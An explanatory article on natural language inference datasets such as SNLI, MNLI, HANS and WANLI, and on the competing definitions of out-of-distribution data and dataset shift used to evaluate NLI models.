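# What counts as out-of-distribution data in natural language inference

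## Natural language inference and its datasets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. Entailment means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, contradiction means it must be false, and neutral means it could be either. Older work often calls the task recognizing textual entailment. Researchers use it mainly to test language understanding. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argue that it suits this purpose because the only hard part of the task is representing the meanings of both sentences well.

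In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave the people who wrote the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) an example of each label for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment because it follows from the premise. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it may or may not be true of the scene.

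NLI labels are less strict than logical relations. Annotators may use what they know about the world, and they have to guess what a sentence refers to. Bowman and colleagues discuss a premise about a boat that sank in the Pacific and a hypothesis that it sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event, and neutral if they do not. Neither assumption works as a general rule. If annotators never assume a shared event, only broad universal claims can contradict each other. Always assuming one would make a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradict a sentence about somebody's lunch. Dataset builders therefore have to choose a convention for when to assume a shared event, and the correct label partly depends on that choice.

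### The making of SNLI and MNLI

Bowman and colleagues used photo captions to remove most of the doubt about whether a premise and hypothesis describe the same scene. Their premises come from Flickr30k, an existing collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 images. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, a worker read one caption without seeing the photo and wrote three more as hypotheses: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. This procedure also made the three labels nearly equally common. About 2,500 workers took part, and the corpus has 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs (for tuning a model) and 10,000 test pairs.

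For about a tenth of the pairs, including all the development and test pairs, four more workers each chose a label. If at least three of the five labels agreed, that label became the "gold" label, which counts as correct. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and about 2% had no majority. In 6.8%, the majority label differed from the one intended by the person who wrote the hypothesis. Most training pairs were not checked this way, so their only label is the one the writer intended.

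SNLI's captions describe visible scenes and rarely involve time, belief or possibility. Williams and colleagues built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI, usually MNLI) to cover a wider range of English. They kept the method, with a worker writing one hypothesis per label, but drew the premises from ten genres. Modal verbs such as "should" appear in 28% of MNLI's development pairs and in fewer than 1% of SNLI's.

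The 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI come from five genres: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. Another five genres have no training pairs: the 9/11 Commission report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, and short posts on linguistics from *Verbatim*. Each of the ten genres has 2,000 development and 2,000 test pairs. Test pairs from the training genres form the "matched" set, and those from the other genres form the "mismatched" set. Researchers disagree about whether the mismatched set counts as out-of-distribution data.

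Individual annotators' labels matched the gold label 88.7% of the time in MNLI, against 89.0% in SNLI. Williams and colleagues had expected more disagreement in MNLI, where a sentence from a government report, for example, comes with no photograph to fix what it is about. They concluded that their annotators shared one definition of the task across genres. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) assumes that the labels also mean the same in SNLI as in MNLI, because the instructions were so similar. That assumption is reasonable, but agreement within each corpus cannot establish it, because two groups of annotators can each be consistent and still draw the line between neutral and contradiction in different places. Williams and colleagues also suggest that users may append SNLI to MNLI as an unusually large eleventh genre, "captions".

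Researchers still use both corpora with much larger models than the datasets were designed for. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for instance, evaluates large language models on the SNLI and MNLI development data.

### Other datasets

Researchers who train a model on SNLI or MNLI have many other sets to test it on. These ten recur:

- RTE combines four of the early Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, with news and Wikipedia text and two labels, entailment and not-entailment. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled this version for a benchmark of nine language tasks.
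- SICK, by Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014), in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, has about 10,000 pairs and three labels. Its premises are image and video descriptions, and its hypotheses come from automatic rules.
- SciTail, by Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018), in *SCITAIL*, turns science exam questions and their right answers into hypotheses and pairs them with sentences from the web. It has 27,026 pairs and no contradictions.
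- FEVER-NLI comes from a fact-checking dataset: the premise is evidence from Wikipedia, and the hypothesis is a claim that the evidence supports, refutes or leaves open.
- QNLI, also from Wang and colleagues, pairs a Wikipedia sentence with a question, and its two labels record whether the sentence answers the question.
- WNLI, from the same benchmark, replaces an ambiguous pronoun in the premise with a possible referent. It has two labels and only 146 test pairs.
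- WANLI, by Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, has 107,885 pairs that the language model GPT-3 wrote on the pattern of MNLI examples and that crowdworkers then labelled and sometimes revised.
- ContractNLI, by Koreeda and Manning (2021), in *ContractNLI*, has whole non-disclosure agreements as premises, 607 of them, and puts the same 17 hypotheses to each.
- ANLI, by Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, consists of hypotheses that people wrote to fool a model.
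- HANS, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, is a template-built set with two labels, in half of which shared words wrongly suggest entailment.

### A dataset as a sample

Any two of these datasets contain different sentences, but so do two random halves of SNLI. Distinguishing a systematic difference between datasets from one due to chance requires the concept of a distribution.

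Here *x* denotes a premise and hypothesis together, and *y* denotes their label. A distribution *p(x, y)* gives every possible labelled pair a probability of being drawn. A dataset is a finite list of draws, (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*xₙ*, *yₙ*). The draws are usually assumed to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no draw influences another and all come from the same *p(x, y)*.

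For SNLI one can spell out roughly what a draw is. Take a caption *c*, choose one of the three labels with equal probability, and have a worker write a hypothesis *h* to suit:

*p(c, h, y) = p(c) × 1/3 × p(h | c, y)*

The first factor depends on which photographs the collection holds and how people described them. The last depends on the wording of the instructions and the habits of the workers, who wrote quickly and for money. Nobody can write either factor down, so the only option is to run the procedure again and collect more pairs.

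In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) call the joint distribution a theoretical construct and give the example that finding a formula for the probability of every image labelled "cat" seems no easier than finding a way to recognize cats. Similarly, anyone who had *p(x, y)* for SNLI could compute the probability of each label for any pair by dividing *p(x, y)* by its sum over the three labels, and would then have the best possible SNLI classifier.

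NLI datasets also lack a clear population to sample from. Hardt and Recht give the example of eligible voters in the United States, who could in principle be picked at random, and then ask the reader to imagine a random sample of spoken English sentences. A population is even harder to define for NLI, because people rarely encounter sentences in pairs that need a label. Wang and colleagues call NLI "a task with no natural input distribution". SNLI's pairs come from a procedure for producing them, and *p(x, y)* describes the output of that procedure.

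Khot and colleagues object that the mainstream datasets have no connection to any end task, and they built SciTail from pairs that arise when a system searches for sentences to answer an exam question. Koreeda and Manning similarly use contracts, which lawyers check for the same few points. Tying a dataset to a real task helps, but its builders still choose what to include. Khot and colleagues kept only sentences on which 80% of annotators agreed. They left out 33,792 that were ambiguous or gave partial support, though a question-answering system would have to deal with those too.

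The examples are also only approximately independent. In SNLI, three pairs typically share a caption, and one person wrote all three hypotheses. Bowman and colleagues therefore put all pairs that share a caption in the same split, so that no test premise appears in training. For ANLI, Nie and colleagues reserved some annotators for the test set, to prevent a model from scoring higher by learning an individual annotator's writing style.

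### What accuracy on a test set estimates

Researchers usually evaluate a classifier on data held back from training. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes dividing the available examples at random, training on perhaps two thirds of them, and testing on the rest only at the end. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

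It works because the quantity of interest is an average over the distribution. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) defines the accuracy of a classifier *f* as an expected value, which for a distribution *p* reads

*Acc_p(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼ₚ [ 1{f(x) = y} ]*

where the bracket is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody can compute this for SNLI, for the reason just given. But the share of correct answers on *n* fresh draws from *p* estimates it, with a standard error of √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*) when the true accuracy is *a*. At 90% accuracy on SNLI's 10,000 test pairs, that gives a margin of about 0.6 percentage points either way at the usual 95% level. On WNLI's 146 test pairs, a model with a true accuracy of 65% has a margin of nearly 8 points.

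The calculation assumes that nobody used the test pairs to choose the model. Popular test sets violate this assumption because researchers try many models on them and keep what scores well. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains that for *k* models chosen without regard to the *n* test pairs, the error of the estimates is on the order of √(log *k*/*n*). If each choice may depend on earlier scores, a simple strategy can produce a bias as large as √(*k*/*n*). With 1,000 models and 10,000 test pairs, these are roughly 2.6 and 32 points, ignoring constants. In practice, overfitting from reuse has been much smaller than the worst case. Replications on popular benchmarks suggest that they still track progress after years of reuse, and Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found no sign of such overfitting on SQuAD, the question-answering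 dataset behind QNLI. Results on SQuAD did change when the test distribution shifted, even slightly.

The held-out method estimates accuracy only on the distribution that the test pairs come from. If they come from a distribution *q* other than *p*, the share of correct answers estimates *Acc_q(f)*. Adding more pairs from *q* improves that estimate but doesn't make it an estimate of *Acc_p(f)*. Without some assumption about how *p* and *q* are related, either accuracy may be much higher than the other.

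Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, one of the strongest NLI models of the time, on MNLI. It scored 72.3% on the matched test set, 72.1% on the mismatched set and 60.7% on SNLI, which is built from image captions. The drop of more than 11 points on SNLI is too large to be sampling error, and SNLI is hardly the more difficult corpus, since the same architecture scored 86.7% on it when trained on captions. The 0.2-point difference between the MNLI sets is well within sampling error, so the five unseen genres in the mismatched set had no measurable effect. Williams and colleagues thought that genre would begin to matter once models fitted the training genres more closely.

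A purely statistical definition of out-of-distribution data is too broad to be of much use in interpreting a score. *Benchmark Inflation* sets the strict criterion that new test data could have been a held-out part of the original dataset, drawn from the same distribution. By that criterion, mismatched MNLI and SNLI both differ from MNLI's training data, though the scores give no reason to treat them alike. Even SNLI's own training and test sets would differ on close inspection, because the training set includes about 4,000 pairs with captions from a different collection, which the test set lacks, and most of the training labels were never put to a majority vote. This leaves open when a second NLI dataset should count as coming from a different distribution, and when the difference matters.

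## Competing definitions of out-of-distribution

NLI researchers use at least five definitions of out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Three depend on where the test data came from, one on its probability distribution, and one on how well a model performs on it.

### Five definitions

Under the *other-dataset* definition, data is OOD if it belongs to a different dataset for the same task. In *DivIL*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on part of SNLI, then treated SNLI's validation data as in-distribution and MNLI's matched and mismatched data as OOD. With ordinary training, the model scored 77.7% on SNLI, 54.4% on matched MNLI and 54.7% on mismatched MNLI. The two MNLI scores are unsurprisingly close, since "matched" and "mismatched" describe whether a genre appears in MNLI's training data, and this model was fine-tuned only on SNLI's captions. The definition is easy to apply,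 but it depends on how dataset builders grouped their data. If Williams and colleagues had included SNLI in MNLI as an eleventh genre, as they suggest users may do, SNLI would not count as OOD for a model trained on MNLI.

The *other-domain* definition also covers parts of a single dataset. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) either paired two similar datasets or split one by its metadata, such as the type of restaurant in a set of reviews. They split MNLI by genre and trained BERT, a pretrained model, on telephone conversations. They then tested it on telephone conversations (81.4%), fundraising letters (82.3%) and face-to-face conversations (80.8%). With about 2,000 test pairs per genre, each score has a margin of error of roughly 1.7 points, so the change of genre had no measurable effect. Hendrycks and colleagues take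 this as a sign of BERT's robustness, but it could also mean that genre makes little difference within MNLI.

In the WANLI paper, Liu and colleagues define OOD data by *independent construction*. They trained copies of one model on different datasets, including MNLI and WANLI, and compared them on a suite of challenge sets. They count these sets as OOD for both MNLI and WANLI because the sets were created "independently of MultiNLI or WANLI". Independence makes the sets suitable for a comparison, since neither training set has the advantage of a shared procedure, but it is a weaker reason to call them OOD. Two teams could independently run SNLI's procedure on the same captions and get nearly the same distribution. Independence can also be partial. HANS contains newly written sentences, but its design is based on a known weakness of existing NLI datasets, in which word overlap is associated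 with entailment.

The *strict* definition is statistical. *p_train* is the distribution of the training data and *p_test* that of the test data, and *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) calls the test data OOD when

*p_train(x, y) ≠ p_test(x, y)*

This condition compares two distributions and does not classify single examples. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines a single sample as OOD if it lies outside the in-distribution set. For a classifier of cats and dogs, OOD samples would include foxes and houses, but also any breed of dog missing from the training data. Applying this definition to NLI would require a rule for which pairs are in-distribution. The rule would have to include some pairs absent from the training set, because otherwise nearly every pair in an ordinary held-out test set would be OOD.

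The *accuracy-drop* definition depends on the model. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) begin with the strict definition, then call a document OOD if it comes from a "significantly different" distribution, and a text classifier OOD if it performs significantly worse on such documents. These three tests can give different results, since text may change a great deal without any loss of accuracy. They also report a consensus that the field has no standard definition of OOD examples.

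Defining OOD data by a drop in accuracy requires a threshold, which can be hard to choose. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier tested on a series of brightness changes. At one brightness level, accuracy fell by about 13%, but the classifier still got more than 80% of the images right, and it is unclear whether those images should count as OOD. The definition also makes it circular to say that models do worse on OOD data.

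### "Out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution"

Some papers say "out-of-domain" instead, and both terms share the abbreviation OOD. Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, reviewed 18 recent papers to see whether the terms mark a real difference. They sorted the papers by experimental setup:

- Setup A: the training and test data come from different datasets.
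- Setup B: they are two subsets of one dataset.
- Setup C: the paper combines A and B.

Eleven papers use setup A alone, three use B, and two use C. Pokharel and Agrawal list another two under "A, B" without explaining how that differs from C. Papers with the same setup do not always use the same term. Of the eleven papers with setup A alone, six say "out-of-domain" and five say "out-of-distribution". Of the six papers that study NLI, three use each term, and five use setup A.

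The counts by term are approximate because Pokharel and Agrawal classify two papers inconsistently. Their table lists Garg and colleagues and Jin and colleagues under "out-of-domain", but they write in the text that both use "out-of-distribution". Judging by their titles, Garg and colleagues' paper uses "out-of-distribution" and Jin and colleagues' uses "out-of-domain".

Earlier authors used "out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution" for different things. According to Pokharel and Agrawal, Dai and colleagues (2007) used "out-of-domain" for data from a related but different domain, and Ovadia and colleagues (2019) used "out-of-distribution" for data that might come from a different time. Pokharel and Agrawal treat the terms as interchangeable in their own experiment, which compares accuracy with the similarity of datasets. This is reasonable, since readers can learn little about an experiment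 from the choice of term.

Research on OOD *detection*, where a system has to flag unusual inputs, often uses the term more narrowly. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), "distribution" should for most tasks mean the distribution of labels, so OOD samples belong to none of the classes in the training data. For example, a picture of a dinosaur is OOD for a classifier with no dinosaur class. Most NLI test sets are not OOD in this sense, because they use the same three labels or merge two of them. The survey also offers a broader definition, under which OOD samples are those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

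Hendrycks and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in two ways in one paper. In their generalization experiments, fundraising letters are OOD for an NLI model that still has to label them correctly. In their detection experiments, they give a classifier of film reviews the text of SNLI pairs, with premise and hypothesis run together. These pairs have no correct label as positive or negative reviews, so the experiments test whether the classifier is less confident on them than on real reviews. A claim that a model "handles OOD data" could therefore mean that it labels the data correctly or that it is less confident on it.

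### Mismatched MNLI, MNLI-hard and other disputed cases

The five definitions give different answers even for some of the most common test sets. For a model trained on MNLI, they come out roughly as follows:

| Test set | Other dataset | Other domain or subset | Independent construction | Strict | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched MNLI | no | yes | no | yes | little or none |
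| MNLI-hard | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| SNLI | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| HANS | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

SNLI has a "no" for independent construction because the builders of MNLI took over its method.

Papers disagree about whether MNLI's mismatched test set is out-of-distribution (OOD). *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) describes both the matched and mismatched test sets as in-distribution. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for OOD accuracy, lists mismatched MNLI as an OOD test for MNLI models, along with SNLI and SICK. It says OOD data should come from a different domain than the original task's data but have the same labels.

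The accuracy results support Utama and colleagues. Their BERT model scored 84.3% on the matched development set and 84.7% on the mismatched one, but 84.6% on the matched test set and 83.3% on the mismatched one. Williams and colleagues had expected genre to matter more once models fitted the training genres better. BERT's matched test score is 12 points higher than the one they reported for ESIM, yet genre still has no consistent effect.

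MNLI-hard is a stranger case, because all of its pairs come from MNLI's own test data. Gururangan and colleagues made it in 2018 with a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. Such a classifier should do no better than guessing, but it does much better, because some words in the hypotheses go with particular labels. Negations, for example, are common in contradictions. The hard subset consists of the test pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. If *g* is that classifier and *p* is the distribution of the full test set, the hard pairs have the distribution

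*p_hard(x, y) = p(x, y) × 1{g(x) ≠ y} / P(g(x) ≠ y)*

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. This differs from *p*, so MNLI-hard is OOD under the strict definition, even though every pair in it was originally a draw from *p*.

Utama and colleagues call MNLI-hard out-of-distribution, though all its pairs come from the full MNLI test sets. Their BERT model scored 76.8% on the hard part of the matched test set and 75.9% on the hard part of the mismatched one, 7.8 and 7.4 points below its scores on the full sets. Accuracy falls because the hard parts leave out the easier pairs.

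Utama and colleagues call data OOD when it lacks the usual link between superficial cues and labels. They therefore classify a subset of the matched test data as OOD and the five unseen genres in mismatched MNLI as in-distribution. Mismatched MNLI keeps the link because crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses under the same instructions. The nearly equal drops on the two hard subsets suggest that the cues help a model about as much in the unseen genres as in the familiar ones. *GLUE-X* instead defines OOD by a change of domain, so "OOD accuracy" means different things in the two papers.

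One method that Utama and colleagues tested, "learned-mixin", reduces the influence of training pairs that a classifier can solve from a known cue, here the wording of the hypothesis. It raised accuracy on the two MNLI-hard subsets from 76.8% to 79.2% and from 75.9% to 78.2%, but lowered accuracy on the full mismatched test set from 83.3% to 80.4%. The method therefore improved OOD accuracy if MNLI-hard is the OOD set, and reduced it if mismatched MNLI is.

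*Understanding Out-of-distribution* (Adila and Kang, 2021) gives a more demanding definition, which requires "different textual genre and sentence structure". Mismatched MNLI would presumably fail this test, because its genres are new but its pairs have the same form as the training pairs. Adila and Kang treat WNLI and RTE as OOD for models trained on MNLI, and WNLI as OOD for models trained on RTE. By their own descriptions of the datasets, only the combination of RTE and WNLI clearly meets both conditions. WNLI differs from MNLI in structure, because each hypothesis copies the premise with a pronoun replaced, but its sentences come from fiction, which is also one of MNLI's training genres. RTE differs from MNLI in its sources, but in both datasets a pair consists of two different sentences. Adila and Kang acknowledge that separating the distributions properly would require choosing datasets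 more carefully.

WANLI's test set is also difficult to classify as in-distribution or OOD for a model trained on MNLI. Its pairs imitate MNLI examples, so it is hardly independent of MNLI. But its label proportions are quite different, which alone makes it OOD in the strict sense. Of its 5,000 test pairs, 37% are entailments, 48% are neutral and 15% are contradictions, whereas MNLI's method produces the three labels in nearly equal numbers.

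### What the strict definition decides

All four test sets in the table are OOD under the strict definition, and so is almost any dataset collected separately from the training data, because changing the source texts, instructions or annotators is likely to change *p(x, y)* at least slightly. Only random splits of one collection reliably share a distribution. The definition therefore does little to distinguish mismatched MNLI from a set of contracts, or to help a researcher choose between them.

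Statistical tests do not settle whether one dataset is out-of-distribution relative to another, because their results depend on sample size. A test on small samples will miss small differences between the datasets, while a test on large enough samples will detect differences too small to matter. Neither result shows whether a model trained on one dataset will perform well on the other.

In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticize defining OOD as merely a difference in distribution. They worry that researchers will mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They propose four narrower categories: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They also ask researchers to state the scope of the shifts they consider.

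One defence of the strict definition, which counts test data as out-of-distribution whenever *p_test* differs from *p_train*, is that it identifies the assumption that has failed. A researcher who trains a model wants a low expected error on *p_test* but has only samples from *p_train*. Held-out accuracy is a sound estimate of test accuracy when the two distributions are equal, so anyone who expects accuracy on MNLI to carry over to contracts needs a further argument. The definition also doesn't depend on a particular model or on how builders divided their data into datasets. This defence seems right, but it supports the definition only as a statement of when the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be sound, not as a useful way to choose test sets.

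It is possible to keep the statistical approach and ask for more than a bare difference. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) introduces a quantity *ρ(ε)* for a pair of distributions. For every event *E* with a probability of at least *ε* in the test distribution,

*P_train(E) ≥ ρ(ε) × P_test(E)*

If *ρ(ε)* is not too small, events that are common in testing cannot have been very rare in training. When *E* is the event that the model mislabels a pair, a test error of at least *ε* can be no larger than the error on the training distribution divided by *ρ(ε)*.

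SNLI and MNLI show how weak this guarantee can be. Modal verbs appear in under 1% of SNLI's development pairs and 28% of MNLI's. If these shares hold for the two distributions, then *ρ(0.28)* is below 1/28 for a model trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI. Such a model could get every pair with a modal verb wrong and lose less than one point of accuracy on SNLI, but 28 points on MNLI. A model trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI does not have this problem with modal verbs, because they are common in its training data and rare in its test data. The strict definition is symmetric, so it does not capture this difference. Nobody can compute *ρ* for real NLI datasets, since it covers every possible event. A single feature such as modal verbs can show that *ρ* is small, but not that it is large.

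### One definition for three lines of research

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, try to bring three separate lines of research under one definition. Research on *domain generalization* tests models on text from new sources, research on *dataset bias* tests them on data without the cues that reveal the labels, and research on *adversarial robustness* alters texts until a model makes mistakes. Li and colleagues define OOD data as data from a distribution *P̃* that is shifted from *P₀*, the distribution behind both the training data and the ordinary test data. They treat all three lines as studies of input shift, in which *P₀(X) ≠ P̃(X)*.

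This is easy to see for new domains, where the texts are plainly different. For dataset bias, Li and colleagues divide the features of an input into general features *g*, which carry information about the label in the true task, and biased features *b*, which predict it only in the training data. If the two are independent once the label *y* is known, then

*P₀(X) = Σ_y P₀(g(X) | y) P₀(b(X) | y) P₀(y)*

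Suppose *b* is the word overlap between premise and hypothesis. In MNLI, high overlap is more common among entailments than among other pairs, so *P₀(b | y)* depends on *y*. In HANS, overlap is high whatever the label. The correct label for any pair stays the same, but pairs that combine high overlap with non-entailment are much more frequent in HANS, which changes the distribution of inputs. The same reasoning applies to MNLI-hard if *b* is the wording of the hypothesis.

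Adversarial examples fit the definition less easily. An attacker starts with a text from *P₀* and misspells a word, substitutes a synonym or rephrases a sentence. Li and colleagues regard the results as draws from a new distribution around the original one. This view is coherent, but the new distribution depends on the attack and often on the model being attacked.

Li and colleagues also point out where their definition may fail. It assumes that both *P₀(Y | X)*, the label of a given input, and *P₀(Y)*, the label proportions, stay fixed. A gradient-based attack can change what a text means, making the original label wrong. Removing a bias can also change the label proportions, as it did in a paraphrase dataset whose builders balanced the labels of pairs with high word overlap. HANS violates the second assumption too, since half of its pairs are entailments, against about a third in MNLI.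 The usual definition of input shift requires only that the correct label for a given pair stays the same, so HANS would qualify if the assumption about label proportions were dropped.

The common definition makes it easier to see how the three lines are related and why, for instance, a test set made from templates can differ from MNLI in style as well as in its cues. But it is nearly as broad as the strict definition, and other researchers use narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude adversarial examples because these are often far removed from real-world performance. *GLUE-X* excludes adversarial sets such as ANLI, on the grounds that they measure robustness and stability more than generalization, but it includes HANS as an OOD test for models trained on RTE.

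The three lines of research also measure success differently. For new domains and debiased data, researchers report ordinary accuracy. For an attack, they usually report the number of queries it needs and its success rate, which is the share of test examples it can alter to fool the model. Li and colleagues consider accuracy meaningless on examples that an attacker selected because the victim model gets them wrong, though it is informative when the same examples are used to test a different model.

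Progress in one line of research also does not reliably carry over to the others. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering biased examples out of the training data could help on debiased test sets, but could also lower accuracy on text from new domains and make models easier to attack. Their explanation is that biased examples still contain useful knowledge about language, which the model loses along with the cues.

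## What can change between two NLI datasets

Under the strict definition, test data is OOD if *p(x, y)* differs in any way from the training distribution. To describe the difference more exactly, one can split the distribution into factors, in either of two ways:

*p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)*

*p(x)* is the probability of drawing a particular premise and hypothesis, and *p(y | x)* is the probability of each label for that pair. *p(y)* is the share of each label, and *p(x | y)* is the probability of a pair among those with that label. Two NLI datasets can then differ in three ways:

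- Input shift: the texts change, *p(x)*, but the correct label for a given pair stays the same.
- Label-proportion shift: the shares of entailment, neutral and contradiction change, *p(y)*.
- Labelling-rule shift: the same pair would get a different label, *p(y | x)*.

These changes can overlap. The proportion of each label, *p(y)*, is the sum of *p(x) p(y | x)* over all pairs, so it can change only if the texts or the labelling rule change too. Label-proportion shift is still worth naming separately because its effect on accuracy is easy to calculate.

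### Two meanings of "label shift"

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, call the field's inconsistent terminology a "disservice". They collected definitions of "covariate shift", the usual name for input shift. Most that mention *p(y | x)* require it to stay the same, but one, from a paper by one of these researchers, requires it to change.

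"Label shift" is now the more confusing term because it is used for two different changes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use it for a change in *p(y)* while *p(x | y)* stays fixed. Their example is a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. During an outbreak, many more patients have pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, use "label shift" for a change in *p(y | x)*. The website of GenBench, their project to classify research on generalization, uses it the same way.

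| What changes | Moreno-Torres and colleagues | Lipton and colleagues | Hupkes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, with the labelling rule fixed | covariate shift | covariate shift | covariate shift |
| Label proportions, with the texts under each label fixed | prior probability shift | label shift | no separate type |
| Labelling rule, with the texts fixed | concept shift | no name | label shift |
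| Texts and labelling rule | no name | no name | full shift |

Confusing a change in label proportions with a change in the labelling rule could lead a researcher to the wrong remedy. Lipton and colleagues estimate the new label proportions from a model's predictions on unlabelled test data, using the model's known error rates. This method cannot work for a changed labelling rule, because the texts, and therefore the predictions, could be identical under both rules.

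The term "concept shift" is also somewhat ambiguous. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses it for images from classes that a classifier has never seen, and uses "covariate shift" for a change of style.

The GenBench taxonomy also has "multiple shifts", for studies that compare more than two distributions, and "assumed shift", for studies whose authors assume without checking that their data differ.

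### Input shift

One set of stress tests for MNLI models includes a test that changes almost nothing but the input text. It adds the words "and true is true" to the end of each hypothesis, which leaves the correct labels and their proportions the same. Another test in the set misspells one word of the premise.

Testing an MNLI model on SNLI is also mostly input shift, if both groups of annotators would label a given pair the same way. This is hard to verify because the two datasets have hardly any pairs in common. No MNLI annotator labelled the SNLI pairs about dogs in a field, for example, so we can only guess *p(y | x)* for those pairs under MNLI's rule. Hupkes and colleagues follow the common assumption that a change of domain is covariate shift, though they acknowledge that it may change the labels as well. A researcher could check by having annotators relabel a sample of one dataset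 under the other's instructions.

### Label-proportion shift

Suppose a model is right on 95% of entailment pairs and on 80% of both neutral and contradiction pairs. If *π* is the share of entailments in the test set, its accuracy is

*0.95π + 0.80(1 − π) = 0.80 + 0.15π*

A model that correctly labels 95% of entailments and 80% of other pairs has an overall accuracy of 85% when a third of the pairs are entailments, as in SNLI and MNLI, and 87.5% when half are. Overall accuracy rises even though the model is the same and the pairs are no easier. Reporting accuracy separately for each label would avoid this problem.

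The calculation assumes that the model's accuracy on each label stays the same. Lipton and colleagues prove that it does if *p(x | y)* is fixed, since the prediction depends on the label only through the text. Real NLI datasets rarely meet this condition. WANLI has fewer contradictions than MNLI, and they are also different sentences, so the calculation explains only part of any difference in accuracy.

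A change in label proportions can also change *p(y | x)*, and with it the best answer for an ambiguous pair, even if everyone understands the labels the same way. Suppose people would write a pair equally often as a neutral example and as a contradiction, and never as an entailment. If the labels are equally common, neutral and contradiction each have a probability of 50%. With WANLI's test proportions of 48% neutral and 15% contradiction, and *p(x | y)* unchanged, the probability of neutral rises to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.15), or 76%.

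Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish these cases by which variable causes the other. They define covariate shift only for problems where the input determines the label, and prior probability shift only for problems where the label determines the input, as a disease determines its symptoms. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) applies the same distinction to data collection, according to whether the text or the label came first.

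In SNLI, workers were given a premise and a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit both. Other workers then voted on the label of each finished test pair. In SciTail, the pairs existed before anyone labelled them. The label proportions are therefore a design choice in SNLI, but in SciTail they depend on what a search returned.

### Labelling-rule shift

The label of an NLI pair often depends on whether both sentences are taken to describe the same event. In SNLI, all five annotators labeled the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road" a contradiction. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* that the label would probably be neutral if the sentences could be about different roads. Entailment labels can change in the same way. In an example from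 Bowman and colleagues, "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York.

SNLI's annotators could assume that both sentences described the same scene. A fact-checking system compares a claim with whatever sentences a search returns, so the two may refer to different things. Chen and colleagues built a test set for this situation, RefNLI, by pairing claims from two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC, with sentences from Wikipedia. They labelled 1,143 pairs themselves, 905 as neutral, 66 as contradictions and 37 as entailments. They called the other 135 "ambiguous" because the right label depended on what the sentences referred to.

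A T5 model correctly labeled 22% of RefNLI's neutral pairs when fine-tuned on SNLI, 42% when fine-tuned on MNLI, and 67% when fine-tuned on ANLI.

The change of rule is probably not the only reason for these low figures. RefNLI's texts and label proportions also differ from SNLI's. Chen and colleagues included only pairs that another NLI model had labelled as entailment or contradiction, so every neutral pair in RefNLI is one that model got wrong.

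Chen and colleagues also filtered the training data, a mixture of five datasets. They removed entailments and contradictions whose two sentences shared few words, because they thought these labels were the most likely to depend on a shared event, and then rebalanced the labels. The share of neutral pairs that the model recognized rose from 54% to 69%. This supports their explanation, but the filter also left neutral as the only label with very low word overlap, so the model may have learned only that low overlap means neutral.

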